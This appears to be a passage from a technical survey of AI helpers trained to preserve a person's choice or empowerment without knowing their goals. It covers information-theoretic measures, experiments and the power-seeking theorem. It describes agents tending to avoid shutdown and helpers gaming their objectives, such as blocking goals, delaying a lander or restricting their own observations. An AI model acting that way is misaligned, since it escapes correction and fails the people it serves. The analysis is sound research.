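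The function u gives the value of each item when it is the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. Suppose the vegetarian meal has u = 10 and v = 0, while the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3. With both on the menu, the person chooses the vegetarian meal, since 10 is more than 4 + 3, but having to resist the hamburger lowers the menu's value from 10 to 7. If the hamburger's temptation rises to 8, the person gives in and the menu is worth only 4, the same as the hamburger alone.

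Gul and Pesendorfer replace Kreps's preference for flexibility with an axiom called Set Betweenness, which says that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the two combined are no better than A and no worse than B. Someone who also satisfies Kreps's axiom must be indifferent between A and the combined menu, so they neither gain from flexibility nor suffer from temptation, though real people may do both. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Temptation Driven Preferences*, argue that Set Betweenness also excludes plausible kinds of temptation. Gorno (2016), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, relaxes Kreps's axioms to cover preferences for both flexibility and commitment. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) also permits a preference for commitment, and tries to identify which kinds of flexibility are unambiguously beneficial.

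Extra options can also do harm by making mistakes more likely. A common model of imperfect choice treats people as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with its value. Suppose the right door is worth 1, every wrong door is worth 0, and the principal picks each door with probability proportional to exp(3 × value). With two doors, they choose correctly 95% of the time. With ten, they do so 69% of the time. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) predicts that a robot which allows for such errors will limit the number of options it offers. It also predicts that the robot will make binding commitments about its future behaviour, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. These predictions come from an analysis of simple situations, not from trials with people.

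Sometimes a principal wants an option closed. Suppose the bottom door leads to a room where the principal gambles. In the morning they ask the helper to use up the key on the top door before noon, but at noon they ask for the key instead. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, the morning request is the person's considered preference, so closing the bottom door is a clear improvement. In Robert Strotz's older theory, the person has different preferences at different times, so closing the door is a clear improvement only if the person at noon benefits too. If the principal always gives in to temptation, the two theories predict the same behaviour, so the helper cannot tell which one to follow by watching the principal.

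## Helping by widening the set of reachable futures

A designer can train a helper to keep the principal's options open without giving it any belief about what the principal wants. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) rewards the helper for the principal's choice, measured by how many states the principal could reach or how varied those states are. The helper learns a policy that maximises the discounted sum of these scores. Because the score does not use the principal's reward, the helper can compute it even when that reward is hidden.

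### Three measures of choice

Discrete choice is the number of states that the principal can reach in n steps:

DCₙ(s) = the number of states s′ for which P(Sₙ = s′ | s) > 0

Here s is the principal's present state and Sₙ is their state n steps later. Suppose the room has eight squares on the principal's side of the wall and four behind each door, and that the principal may stand still. With a long enough horizon n, the principal can reach 8 squares without help, 12 if the helper opens the top door, and 16 if it hands over the key. The key gives the highest count because the principal could use it to reach any square behind either door, even though they couldn't go through both. A helper that maximises discrete choice therefore hands over the key whatever it believes about the principal's goal.

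If the horizon is too short, the helper can have no reason to act. For example, if the doors are five steps away and the horizon n is 3, the principal can reach the same squares whether the helper opens a door, hands over the key or waits.

Entropic choice is the entropy of the principal's state after n steps:

ECₙ(s) = H(Sₙ | s) = −Σ P(s′) log₂ P(s′), summed over the states s′

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and is 0 bits when the outcome is certain. If a principal with the key ends up behind each door half the time, entropic choice between the two doors is 1 bit. If they go through the top door 95% of the time, it is 0.29 bits. Discrete choice is two in both cases, because it counts unlikely outcomes the same as likely ones. But entropic choice depends on the principal's policy, so computing it requires a model of that policy.

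Immediate choice is the entropy of the principal's policy in the present state:

IC(s) = H(π(· | s))

Immediate choice requires only the probabilities of the principal's next action, so the helper does not have to look ahead. It equals entropic choice over one step if each action leads with certainty to a different state, but it overstates the principal's influence if several actions have the same result. For example, a principal who presses one of four dead buttons at random has 2 bits of immediate choice but no influence.

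### Random variety is not control

A helper could raise the entropy of the principal's future by behaving unpredictably. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide which door to open, and the principal walks through whichever one opens. The principal ends up behind each door half the time, which gives 1 bit of entropy even though the principal didn't choose the door. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore condition entropic choice on h, the helper's actions over those n steps, so that it becomes H(Sₙ | s, h). Given the helper's action, the principal's destination is certain and the score is 0. A principal who has the key and uses each door half the time still scores 1 bit.

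The standard decomposition of entropy shows what the conditioning removes:

H(Sₙ | s) = H(Sₙ | s, h) + I(Sₙ; h | s)

The last term is the mutual information between the helper's actions and the principal's later state, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Conditioning subtracts this term.

Conditioning on the helper's actions can still leave randomness that nobody controls. If a floor throws the principal onto one of ten squares at random at every step, the discrete choice is 10 and the entropic choice is 3.3 bits, with or without the conditioning. In a room without this randomness, where the principal can pick one of two squares and stay there, the discrete choice is 2 and the entropic choice is at most 1 bit. Both measures rank the floor higher, even though the principal has no control there. Empowerment, the subject of the next section, addresses this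 by measuring how much the principal's own actions determine the outcome.

### The power-seeking theorem

Having more reachable states does not by itself show that the principal is better off. To make that connection, Franzmeyer and colleagues borrow a result from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. That paper asks whether intelligent agents would tend to gather power whatever their goals. It defines the power of a state as the average value an agent could obtain from there, across a distribution of possible reward functions:

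POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

As before, V*(s) is the best value attainable from state s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay in a state or move permanently to one other, the state's power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. The random floor has a power of only 1/2, because the agent cannot choose among the ten squares. This measure therefore ranks the quiet room above the floor, the reverse of the ranking by choice.

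The main argument works by swapping rewards between states. In the paper's example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down permanently. It cannot return from either room. Each room has two inner squares that the agent can move between. On the right it can stay in either square, but on the left it can stay in only one. The right-hand room therefore contains a copy of the left-hand room, in the sense that relabelling the squares turns everything the agent could do on the left into something it could do on the right.

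If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching squares makes going right strictly better. Each reward function that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right. So among all the functions made by reassigning a reward function's values to the states, at least as many favour the right as favour the left, which is what the paper means by "most".

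The result for optimal actions holds at any discount factor under two conditions. First, the futures available after one action must contain a relabelled copy of the futures available after the other. Second, the agent must have no other way into either set of states. Larger environments seldom have such exact symmetry. Turner and colleagues also prove a theorem for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Its conditions are easier to meet because it compares only the patterns of states in which the agent could stay indefinitely. The theorem implies that such agents tend to avoid shutdown, since shutdown is a single state with no way out.

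"Most" allows a tie, but having a strictly larger set of useful options rules out the reverse result. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens the bound for the example with two rooms, showing that avoiding shutdown maximises average reward for at least three-quarters of the reassignments of any reward function.

### From most rewards to one person

Franzmeyer and colleagues apply this reasoning to the principal. If states with more options are better under most reward functions, a helper that moves the principal towards such states will usually help, whatever the principal's reward is. However, an actual principal has only one reward function. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises this objection to the original use of the theorem, arguing that an agent acts on its actual values, not on rearrangements of them. In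 his example, an agent values shutdown at 3, the two inner squares on the left at 2 each and those on the right at 1 each. Exchanging the values of shutdown and one square on the right makes going right best, but an agent with the original values still prefers to shut down.

The objection applies differently to a helper. A designer who does not know which principal the helper will meet has good reason to care about the whole range of possible rewards. But the theorem counts every reassignment equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rewards may be more likely than others. People's wants are not spread evenly over the states of a room. If nine people in ten want the one square with a chair on it, most of the reassignments describe people the helper will almost never meet.

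Counting also depends on how the designer divides the world into states. Thorstad illustrates this by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless, similar states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, even though a sensible agent would regard it as little different from shutdown. Choice measures have the same weakness. Suppose the helper in our room can only open doors. The top door leads to a kitchen of four squares, and the bottom door leads to an empty hall of forty. Discrete choice favours opening the hall for every principal, even a very hungry one.

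Even where the theorem applies, it does not show that maximising the number of reachable states is the right objective. It compares two sets of futures only when one contains a copy of the other, while discrete choice compares any two sets by size. It also describes optimal behaviour in finite, fully observable environments, but real principals make mistakes. The average behind POWER can also mislead. Suppose one route is worth 1 to nine principals in ten and nothing to the tenth principal, while another is worth 10 to the tenth principal and nothing to the others. The second route has the higher average, 1 against 0.9, although nine principals in ten would prefer the first. Turner and colleagues describe a related problem in an environment where seeking power is a detour under most reward functions.

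### What the experiments found

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their helpers with simulated principals in gridworlds, a foraging task and a game of tag. In the gridworlds, the helper opened a door for the principal when its measure of the principal's choice covered many future steps. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, it instead blocked a dead end that contained the principal's goal.

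A small calculation suggests why. On open floor, a principal who can move one square in any of four directions or stand still can reach 13 squares within two steps. At the far end of a long corridor one square wide, they can reach only 3. With a two-step horizon, the helper therefore loses 10 points for every step the principal spends there. A high discount factor gives these later losses more weight. If the principal arrives in four steps, the first loss keeps 81% of its weight with γ = 0.95 but only 0.2% with γ = 0.2. A longer horizon would reduce the loss, because the count would include squares the principal could reach by walking back out.

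This is the paper's clearest evidence that giving a principal more choice can make a helper less helpful. The principal wanted to be in a place with few exits, but the helper's reward was low there for that very reason. More training on the same reward would not correct this, since the helper was maximising what the designers had specified. Lengthening the horizon fixes this case, but a designer who does not know the principal's goal cannot check in advance that the horizon is long enough.

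Results were much better in level-based foraging, where agents with different skill levels collect items, some of which require the combined levels of several agents. Over five training runs with different random seeds, the helper trained on choice performed almost as well as one trained on the principal's true reward, even though the first helper had no access to that reward.

In the tag game, pursuers chase the principal and the helper can protect it. Across their environments, Franzmeyer and colleagues report that helpers trained to increase the principal's choice performed comparably to agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. Tag is a favourable test for the method because a principal who is being chased benefits from room to move, whatever else they want. Foraging is also favourable because a helper makes more items available. The dead end is a harder test because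 it separates having options from getting what one wants.

### Undecided and resolute principals

Another problem with immediate choice is that it measures how undecided the principal is. Suppose a principal who already has the key is equally likely to head for either door. Their immediate choice is 1 bit. If they later head for the top door 97% of the time, it falls to 0.19 bits, although both doors are as available as before. A helper trained on this score would lose reward whenever its principal became more certain.

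It could even do better by keeping the key. With the key, the Boltzmann-rational principal from the previous section goes to the right door 95% of the time and so has 0.28 bits of immediate choice. Without the key, neither door will open and both are worth 0, so the principal tries each handle half the time. That gives 1 bit, which is more than three times as much choice by this measure.

Entropic choice avoids part of the problem, because trying either of two locked handles leaves the principal in the same place. But if entropic choice is calculated from the principal's actual policy, it also falls when the principal settles on a course of action. Discrete choice doesn't fall in that case, as long as it counts every state the principal could reach, including through actions they would never choose. It therefore comes closest to measuring what the principal could do, though it ignores whether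 the differences between those states matter to them.

### Too many options, and other people's options

Discrete choice rises with every new option, even when the principal cannot handle them all. For a robot that limits the options it offers to people who make mistakes, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives a best number. Suppose each of k options fulfils a different goal, and the person picks the one they want with the Boltzmann probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The robot's score adds up these probabilities over all k goals after raising each to a power z greater than 1, which makes unreliable success count for less:

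score(k) = k · (e^β / (e^β + k − 1))^z

Adding an option adds a goal but makes every choice less reliable. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number:

k* ≈ (e^β − 1) / (z − 1)

With β = 3 and z = 2, the best menu has about 19 options, but the principal picks the right one only 53% of the time. A designer who wanted more dependable choices would need a higher z, and with z = 3 the best menu has 9 or 10 options. Discrete choice would always score 40 options above 19, so it needs some correction like this when the principal makes mistakes.

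The score also leaves out other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) groups choice with other objectives that do not require a model of the person's goals. It notes that earlier tests either paired one assistant with one simulated user or treated the user and bystanders as adversaries, and it shows that assisting a user can disempower a bystander. This could easily happen in the room if a second person needed the same key to get out. A helper rewarded only for the principal's choice would give the principal the key and receive the same reward whether or not the other person was then locked in.

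## Helping by increasing the person's control over outcomes

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, borrowing from the theory of communication. They treated the environment as a channel, like a telephone line, with the agent's actions as its input and a later state as its output. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information that the actions could carry about the later state. Variety that comes from chance doesn't increase a principal's empowerment, because the measure includes only what the principal's own actions determine.

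### Control as information

*AvE*, which applies the idea to helping people, gives the definition as

empowerment(s) = max I(A; Sₙ | s), over all probability distributions for A

Here A is a sequence of n actions that the principal could take from state s, and Sₙ is the state at the end of it. The mutual information I is the uncertainty about where the principal will end up, less what remains for someone who knows which actions they took:

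I(A; Sₙ | s) = H(Sₙ | s) − H(Sₙ | A, s)

Suppose the principal stands at the wall with the key and can try either door. If they try each one half the time, the uncertainty about where they end up is 1 bit. Knowing which door they tried removes all of it, so their empowerment is 1 bit. Without the key, both attempts leave them where they are, so their empowerment is 0. If a faulty mechanism opens the wrong door one time in ten, knowing which door they tried leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and their empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. On the random floor, knowing the principal's actions removes no uncertainty, so their empowerment is 0.

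If the helper has opened only the top door, the score in this example is again 1 bit, because ending up in front of a locked door is also a distinct outcome. If the principal can also stand still, the key gives them three outcomes to choose from, for a score of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, but opening only the top door still gives them two.

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the principal can reach. In the room of sixteen squares, that gives 3 bits without help, 3.58 with the top door open and 4 with the key. Empowerment therefore ranks the helper's actions in the same order as a count of reachable states, and it also overvalues large empty halls. But it does not reward the helper merely for opening doors. In an example from *AvE*, one door the robot can open is too small for the person and another leads to a place they can already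 reach, so opening either leaves the person's empowerment unchanged.

Empowerment does not rule out Pettit's friendly doorkeeper either. A helper that keeps the key and opens whichever door the principal points to gives the principal 1 bit of empowerment, the same as handing over the key would, because the principal's pointing determines which door opens.

### What the principal could do and what they do

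Calculating empowerment means searching for the distribution of actions that would carry the most information about future states. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* skips this search and measures the information carried by the principal's actual actions, which it calls effective empowerment. A helper can observe these actions, but it has no data on how a more capable principal might have acted.

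The two measures can disagree completely. If both doors are open and the principal always takes the top one, their empowerment is 1 bit but their effective empowerment is 0, because an action that never varies carries no information. A decisive principal therefore looks powerless, as they did under measures of immediate choice. Effective empowerment does correct one fault of those measures, since a principal who tries two locked handles at random now scores 0.

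*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between potential and effective empowerment with a hiker. At the top of a mountain, the hiker could take any of several trails down, so their potential empowerment, the maximum that Klyubin and colleagues had in mind, is high. If the hiker takes different trails on different days, their effective empowerment is high too. A hiker who stays at the peak has high potential empowerment but low effective empowerment.

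The score depends on whether the principal's behaviour is measured across all the goals they might have or for one known goal. Suppose half the people a helper meets always want the top door, the other half always want the bottom one, and the helper cannot tell them apart. Their combined behaviour carries 1 bit of information about the outcome, but the behaviour of someone whose goal the helper already knows carries 0 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that when each goal leads to fixed behaviour, all the information in people's actions about the outcome is information about which goal they had. Their actions can carry more information than that only if they act partly at random, which a person pursuing a goal has reason to avoid.

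### AvE and the spread of random futures

In small environments with known transition probabilities, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can calculate empowerment exactly. Larger environments have too many states and action sequences, so *AvE* uses a substitute. From the present state, a program simulates several random sequences of actions, notes where each one ends and calculates the variance of those end states. The helper's reward is

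R = R_original + c · (estimated empowerment)

R_original covers anything else the designer wants, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the empowerment term.

This substitute needs a simulator that can start from any state and try out actions without real consequences, which is available for a video game but not for a house. Variance also reflects how far apart the outcomes are rather than how many there are. Two end points ten steps apart have a variance of 25, while ten end points in a row, one step apart, have a variance of 8.25. The first case scores higher even though the principal has only 1 bit of control there, compared with up to 3.3 bits in the second. Chance can also spread out the end points, so the substitute works only if random disturbances are small and much the same everywhere.

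The first tests took place in a gridworld where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The helper could push the blocks but could not see the person's goal. When the person was boxed in at the centre, a helper that calculated empowerment by counting end states freed them to reach the goal in all 100 trials, taking 4.8 steps on average. A helper using the variance substitute also succeeded every time, averaging 6.71 steps. A rival helper inferred the goal from the person's movements. It succeeded every time, averaging 2.57 steps, when it chose between two candidate goals that included the right one. It succeeded in half the trials when it treated every square as a possible goal, and in 55% when neither of its two candidates was the true goal.

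The inferring helper failed by pushing a block onto the goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the helper no further evidence, so it never moved the block away. An empowerment-based helper would have moved it, because a blocked square reduces the person's options whether or not they want to go there. But when the inferring helper had good candidate goals, the empowerment-based approach took nearly twice as many steps.

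In the user study, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A learning program called the copilot shared the controls. It could see the craft's motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the landing site. After 25 practice rounds, each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained with the empowerment term and 50 with one trained without it. The order varied between participants, and nobody told them how the copilots differed.

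Players landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001). They also rated the empowerment copilot higher for making parts of the task easier (6.4 out of 7, against 5.55). They rated their control over the craft higher too (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions, so the evidence for better landings is stronger than the evidence for a greater sense of control. Some players' comments suggested that the copilot steadied the craft but interfered with their sideways steering.

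Both copilots also received a reward for landing at the correct site during training, and the weight c on empowerment was only 0.001. The experiment therefore tested a small empowerment bonus added to the real objective. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered without ever landing.

### Learning empowerment without a simulator

Empowerment via Successor Representations, the method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, estimates effective empowerment from recorded experience. It first chooses how far ahead to look at random. The future state s⁺ lies K steps away, and the probability of each K shrinks by the discount factor γ with every extra step, so near futures count for more than distant ones. The helper then tries to maximise

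E = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ · I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the principal's action at step t. Because the sum runs over time, the helper gains by doing things now that give the principal control later, such as crossing the room to fetch a key. A version that considered only the immediate gain did much worse in the paper's gridworld.

The mutual information is the average of a logarithm:

log [ P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

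This compares how likely a future is after the principal's action with how likely it was before anyone knew the action. Estimating either probability directly is hard when states are images, so the method trains neural networks to produce three lists of numbers, called representations. If h is the helper's action, they are:

- φ(s, h, a), which describes the present, including both players' actions
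- φ′(s, h), which describes the present without the principal's action
- ψ(s⁺), which describes a future state

Training works like a matching game. The program takes a batch of recorded moments and, for each one, a state that really followed it. Let xᵢ represent the i-th moment and yᵢ the future that followed. The networks adjust to maximise the contrastive objective

Σᵢ [ log( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ) ) + log( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·yᵢ) ) ]

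The product xᵢ·yᵢ is a matching score. The first term rewards picking out the true future of a given moment from all the futures in the batch, and the second rewards picking out the true moment for a given future. Training uses this objective once with φ as x and once with φ′ as x.

After enough training, φ·ψ approximates the logarithm of P(s⁺ | s, h, a) / P(s⁺), up to a constant, and φ′·ψ approximates the logarithm of P(s⁺ | s, h) / P(s⁺), up to another. Subtracting one from the other cancels P(s⁺) and leaves the required comparison. The helper's reward is therefore

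r = (φ(s, h, a) − φ′(s, h)) · ψ(s⁺)

Suppose a quarter of all recorded future states are behind the top door. A principal who has the key and is equally likely to choose either door tries the top one and goes through. Leaving out the constants, the first score is log₂(1/0.25), or 2, and the second is log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1, so the helper's reward is 1 bit. If the wall is locked, the principal stays in place whatever they try, so the scores are equal and the helper's reward is zero.

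The method alternates between improving the representations and training the helper on this reward. It never estimates what the principal wants, but it has to observe the principal's actions, which may be hard outside a simulation. The helper also has to learn by trial and error alongside the principal. The method assumes the principal and the helper see the same state. If the helper could restrict its own observations, it could raise its reward without helping the principal.

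### An average, not a maximum

The paper interprets this objective geometrically. Each of the principal's actions leads to a probability distribution over future states. One remark equates the mutual information with the distance from the average of these distributions to the furthest one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If that were right, a helper that maximised effective empowerment would extend the limits of what the principal could do.

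The remark does not hold for every policy, because mutual information is the average of these distances, weighted by how often the principal takes each action. Suppose the principal takes the top door 95% of the time. The distance is log₂(1/0.95), or 0.07 bits, for the top door and log₂(1/0.05), or 4.32 bits, for the bottom one. The mutual information is the weighted average, 0.29 bits, while the maximum distance is 4.32 bits. If the principal never takes the bottom door, the mutual information is 0 and the maximum distance is infinite.

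The average and the maximum are equal when the principal chooses actions with the probabilities that carry the most information, such as one half for each of the two doors, so the geometric interpretation fits potential empowerment. Ji and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the earlier paper, define effective empowerment as an average distance and keep the maximum for potential empowerment. The mistake doesn't affect the training method, since the reward already averages over the actions the principal takes.

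*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) tries to find the maximum, or potential empowerment, by searching over sets of policies. An imperfect search gives only a lower bound. Like Ji and colleagues' work, the paper studies agents that increase their own control. Its measure might also be useful for agents that help others, but the paper provides no evidence about helping.

### Does more empowerment bring more reward?

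A principal wants results, and control is useful to them mainly as a means. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* offers a theorem that connects the two. If γ is close enough to 1, then

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

where E is the effective empowerment defined above, J is the reward the principal collects, averaged over everything they might want, e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably the principal picks better actions. Rearranged, the theorem guarantees a minimum reward of (e/β)√E. With β = 1 and E = 0.04, the principal receives at least 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. With β = 3 the minimum is 0.18, so the guarantee is weaker for a principal who makes fewer mistakes.

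Raising the guaranteed minimum reward does not necessarily raise the actual average. A helper could raise the minimum from 0.2 to 0.4 while the average fell from 0.8 to 0.6. The theorem also can hold only on the reward scale used in its proof, because adding the same constant to every reward would change J without changing the principal's behaviour or empowerment.

The proof assumes that rewards are uniformly distributed, meaning that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely. In reality, people want some states more often than others, and the paper notes that other distributions would need a correction favouring those states. Ji and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states, high potential empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a new reward, provided the distribution of rewards has no preferred direction. Without that condition, a highly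 empowered state may offer no such benefit. With continuous states, even unlimited empowerment may bring only a negligible benefit.

The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable, but its proof relies on the stronger condition that the principal's location in the long run does not depend on their current location or latest action. The room with one key could meet the stated assumption at the start, since the principal might end up behind either door. It violates the stronger condition because the key works only once, so opening the top door keeps the bottom one shut for good. The guarantee therefore does not cover irreversible decisions, where preserving options matters most. In environments it does cover, a single action may have little effect on the distant future, so the guaranteed minimum may be small.

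The remaining assumption is that the principal is Boltzmann-rational. Suppose instead that someone has crossed the wires, so that the top handle opens the bottom door and the bottom handle opens the top door, and the principal never notices. Their action still determines the outcome and carries 1 bit of information, but they always end up behind the wrong door. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that rewiring outcomes in this way leaves the mutual information between goals and outcomes unchanged, even when it reduces every chance of success to zero.

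Maximising potential empowerment can favour a useless environment. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. In one arrangement, the helper blocks all the goals but lets the person flip any of seven switches that affect nothing else. The person can flip one switch or do nothing at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories and log₂ 512 = 9 bits of empowerment. In the other arrangement, the switches don't work, but the person can reach any goal at any step. There are 4 × 3 = 12 histories in which the person reaches a goal and one in which nothing happens, which gives log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. A helper that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the first arrangement, in which the person can't reach any goal.

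The objection is weaker against effective empowerment, because people pursuing their goals would probably leave the switches alone. But it would apply again if they flipped the switches at random, since the score does not separate aimless variety from progress toward a goal.

### Simulated kitchens and moving blocks

The experiments with Empowerment via Successor Representations began with the block-pushing gridworld. With two blocks, the new method and *AvE*'s rollout method reached similar rewards, though the new method learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, the new method earned much more reward, and *AvE*'s rollout method did worse than a helper that moved at random. Helpers that inferred the goal or reward also failed on all but the easiest version.

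A harder test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by preparing dishes. The principal was a program trained to imitate recorded human play. The reward-inference helper estimated a reward function from the principal's behaviour and then tried to maximise it. Average scores in the three kitchens were as follows.

| Kitchen | Successor representations | Reward inference | Random rollouts | Random helper |
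|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The new method came first in all three kitchens, beating the random helper by 21%, 40% and 32%. In the coordination ring, where the cooks pass things around a ring-shaped kitchen, it waited for the principal to put an onion in a pot. It then added one to the same pot, although another was nearly full, so the principal's choice of pot mattered more.

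The comparison with reward inference is limited by a weak baseline. The reward-inference helper barely beat random play in one kitchen, roughly matched it in another, and scored far below it in the cramped room. A helper that does worse than random play has probably learned a wrong reward or failed to act on it. Beating it shows that the empowerment method works where this particular method fails, but not that a competent estimate of the reward would be less useful. The result in the coordination ring also comes from only five training runs.

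All of these principals were simulated, so they would put up with a clumsy helper for as long as training required. Real people might give up, adapt to it or change what they wanted. In the kitchens, every principal had the same kind of goal, serving dishes, so the experiments do not test whether empowerment helps people with very different goals.

### Language models that stop at a decision

Researchers have since applied empowerment training to coding assistants built on language models. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that begins well but then includes a decision the programmer would have made differently. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to write the predictable part and stop before the decision.

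Their method, called Empower, starts with finished programs. It cuts each one at a random point and asks how likely a language model finds the text that follows. It then selects the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η

and trains the assistant to produce exactly that continuation. The threshold η (eta) controls how predictable the text must be. With η = 0.32 the language model must give the whole continuation a probability of at least 80%, and with η = 4 about 6% is enough.

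The link to empowerment comes from an inequality. The information that a programmer's next word carries about the future text cannot exceed the entropy of that word:

I(next word; future text) ≤ H(next word)

A predictable word has low entropy, so writing it gives the programmer little control, and the assistant may as well write it. But an unpredictable word might not matter either. If a programmer can call a variable either "total" or "result", the choice may be hard to predict and will show up throughout the later text, so it counts as influence even though it makes no difference to what the program does. In effect, the method trains the assistant to complete predictable text rather than using reinforcement learning to optimize the programmer's later control.

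The training data consisted of 4,138 competitive programming questions, each with a solution written by another language model, Gemma 3. Gemma 3 then played the programmer in a simulated test on 554 new problems, and solved more of them with the Empower assistant than with any alternative, including assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length. Its success rate with Empower was on average 192% higher than with one of these trained alternatives.

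In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which. One assistant used Empower with η = 4. The other was the same language model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per suggestion.

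Of the 18 participants, 14 (78%) said they would most enjoy using Empower (p = 0.015). A smaller majority, 61%, found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be due to chance. Participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, and afterwards deleted 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion with Empower, compared with 12.91 with the other. Empower also interrupted less, making about 208 suggestions per person compared with 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person for Empower and 21 for the other assistant, so most participants preferred Empower even though it did less of their work.

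This result fits the theory, but people may simply like short, infrequent suggestions. The user study did not include an untrained assistant with a tighter limit, which might have done as well. The researchers also did not measure whether programmers kept more control over the finished program, and a preference formed in 15 minutes is weak evidence that they did. *Who's in Charge?* warns that systems optimised for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's long-term empowerment. Ellis and colleagues add that real software differs from competition problems in style and difficulty, so the method may need a better way of judging what is predictable.

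### When a person wants to give up options

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* raises a problem with its own objective of increasing a person's control over outcomes. A family that has a child has fewer choices about where to go on holiday, yet nobody would want a helper that hindered families from having children. Many other worthwhile goals also reduce people's choices, including getting married, pursuing a career and buying a house.

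In the room, a principal who holds the key and can also stand still has 1.58 bits of empowerment. Once they have used the key and gone through the top door, they can only stay there or come back, so they have 1 bit. A helper that maximises potential empowerment therefore loses 0.58 bits when the principal reaches their goal, which gives it a reason to delay them. This happened in Lunar Lander, where a copilot with too much weight on empowerment kept the craft hovering and stopped its player from landing, because a craft in the air can still go almost anywhere and a landed one no longer moves.

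Effective empowerment reduces the problem because it excludes futures that the principal never acts to bring about. If a couple would not have taken certain holidays anyway, missing them because of a child does not count as a loss. But if the parents' days follow a more fixed routine after the child is born, their actions carry less information, and a helper that adds up empowerment over many years could still favor not having the child.

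Having a child also opens up futures that childless people don't have, so it might increase the parents' empowerment if the state describes family life in as much detail as travel. The helper would then have a reason to encourage the couple to have a child, which is hardly better than having a reason to discourage them. Either way, the helper would have a reason to influence a decision that belongs to the couple, based on a score that depends on how the designer describes the world.

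Giving empowerment a small weight, as in the lander study, limits the damage, but the helper then needs another source for its goal. The copilots were rewarded for landing at the right site, but a helper has no such signal when its principal's reward is hidden. Another possibility is to penalise the helper only for options it closes itself, so that its score is unaffected when the principal closes their own. The coding assistant comes closest to this, because it learns where to stop writing and gains nothing from keeping the programmer undecided afterwards.

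## Helping people reach many possible goals

Empowerment assigns a full bit of control to the principal with the cross-wired door handles, even though that principal always ends up behind the wrong door. Goal-based power reflects this failure because it measures how well a person could attain each goal in a set of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed goal-based power as an objective for AI systems in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, by the same researchers, derives a revised version from axioms.

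The helper needs a list of possible goals, a model of how the person would behave if they pursued each one, and a model of how the world responds. It holds no belief about which goal the person has. The choice of measure matters in practice. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues scored states in random one-step environments by goal-based power, empowerment and a third, related measure. The scores were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

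### From one goal to one person's power

In this framework, a goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. The person's capability C for goal g in state s is

- C(s, g) = 1 if s already belongs to g
- C(s, g) = 0 if the world has reached an end state outside g
- C(s, g) = γₕ · E[C(s′, g)] otherwise

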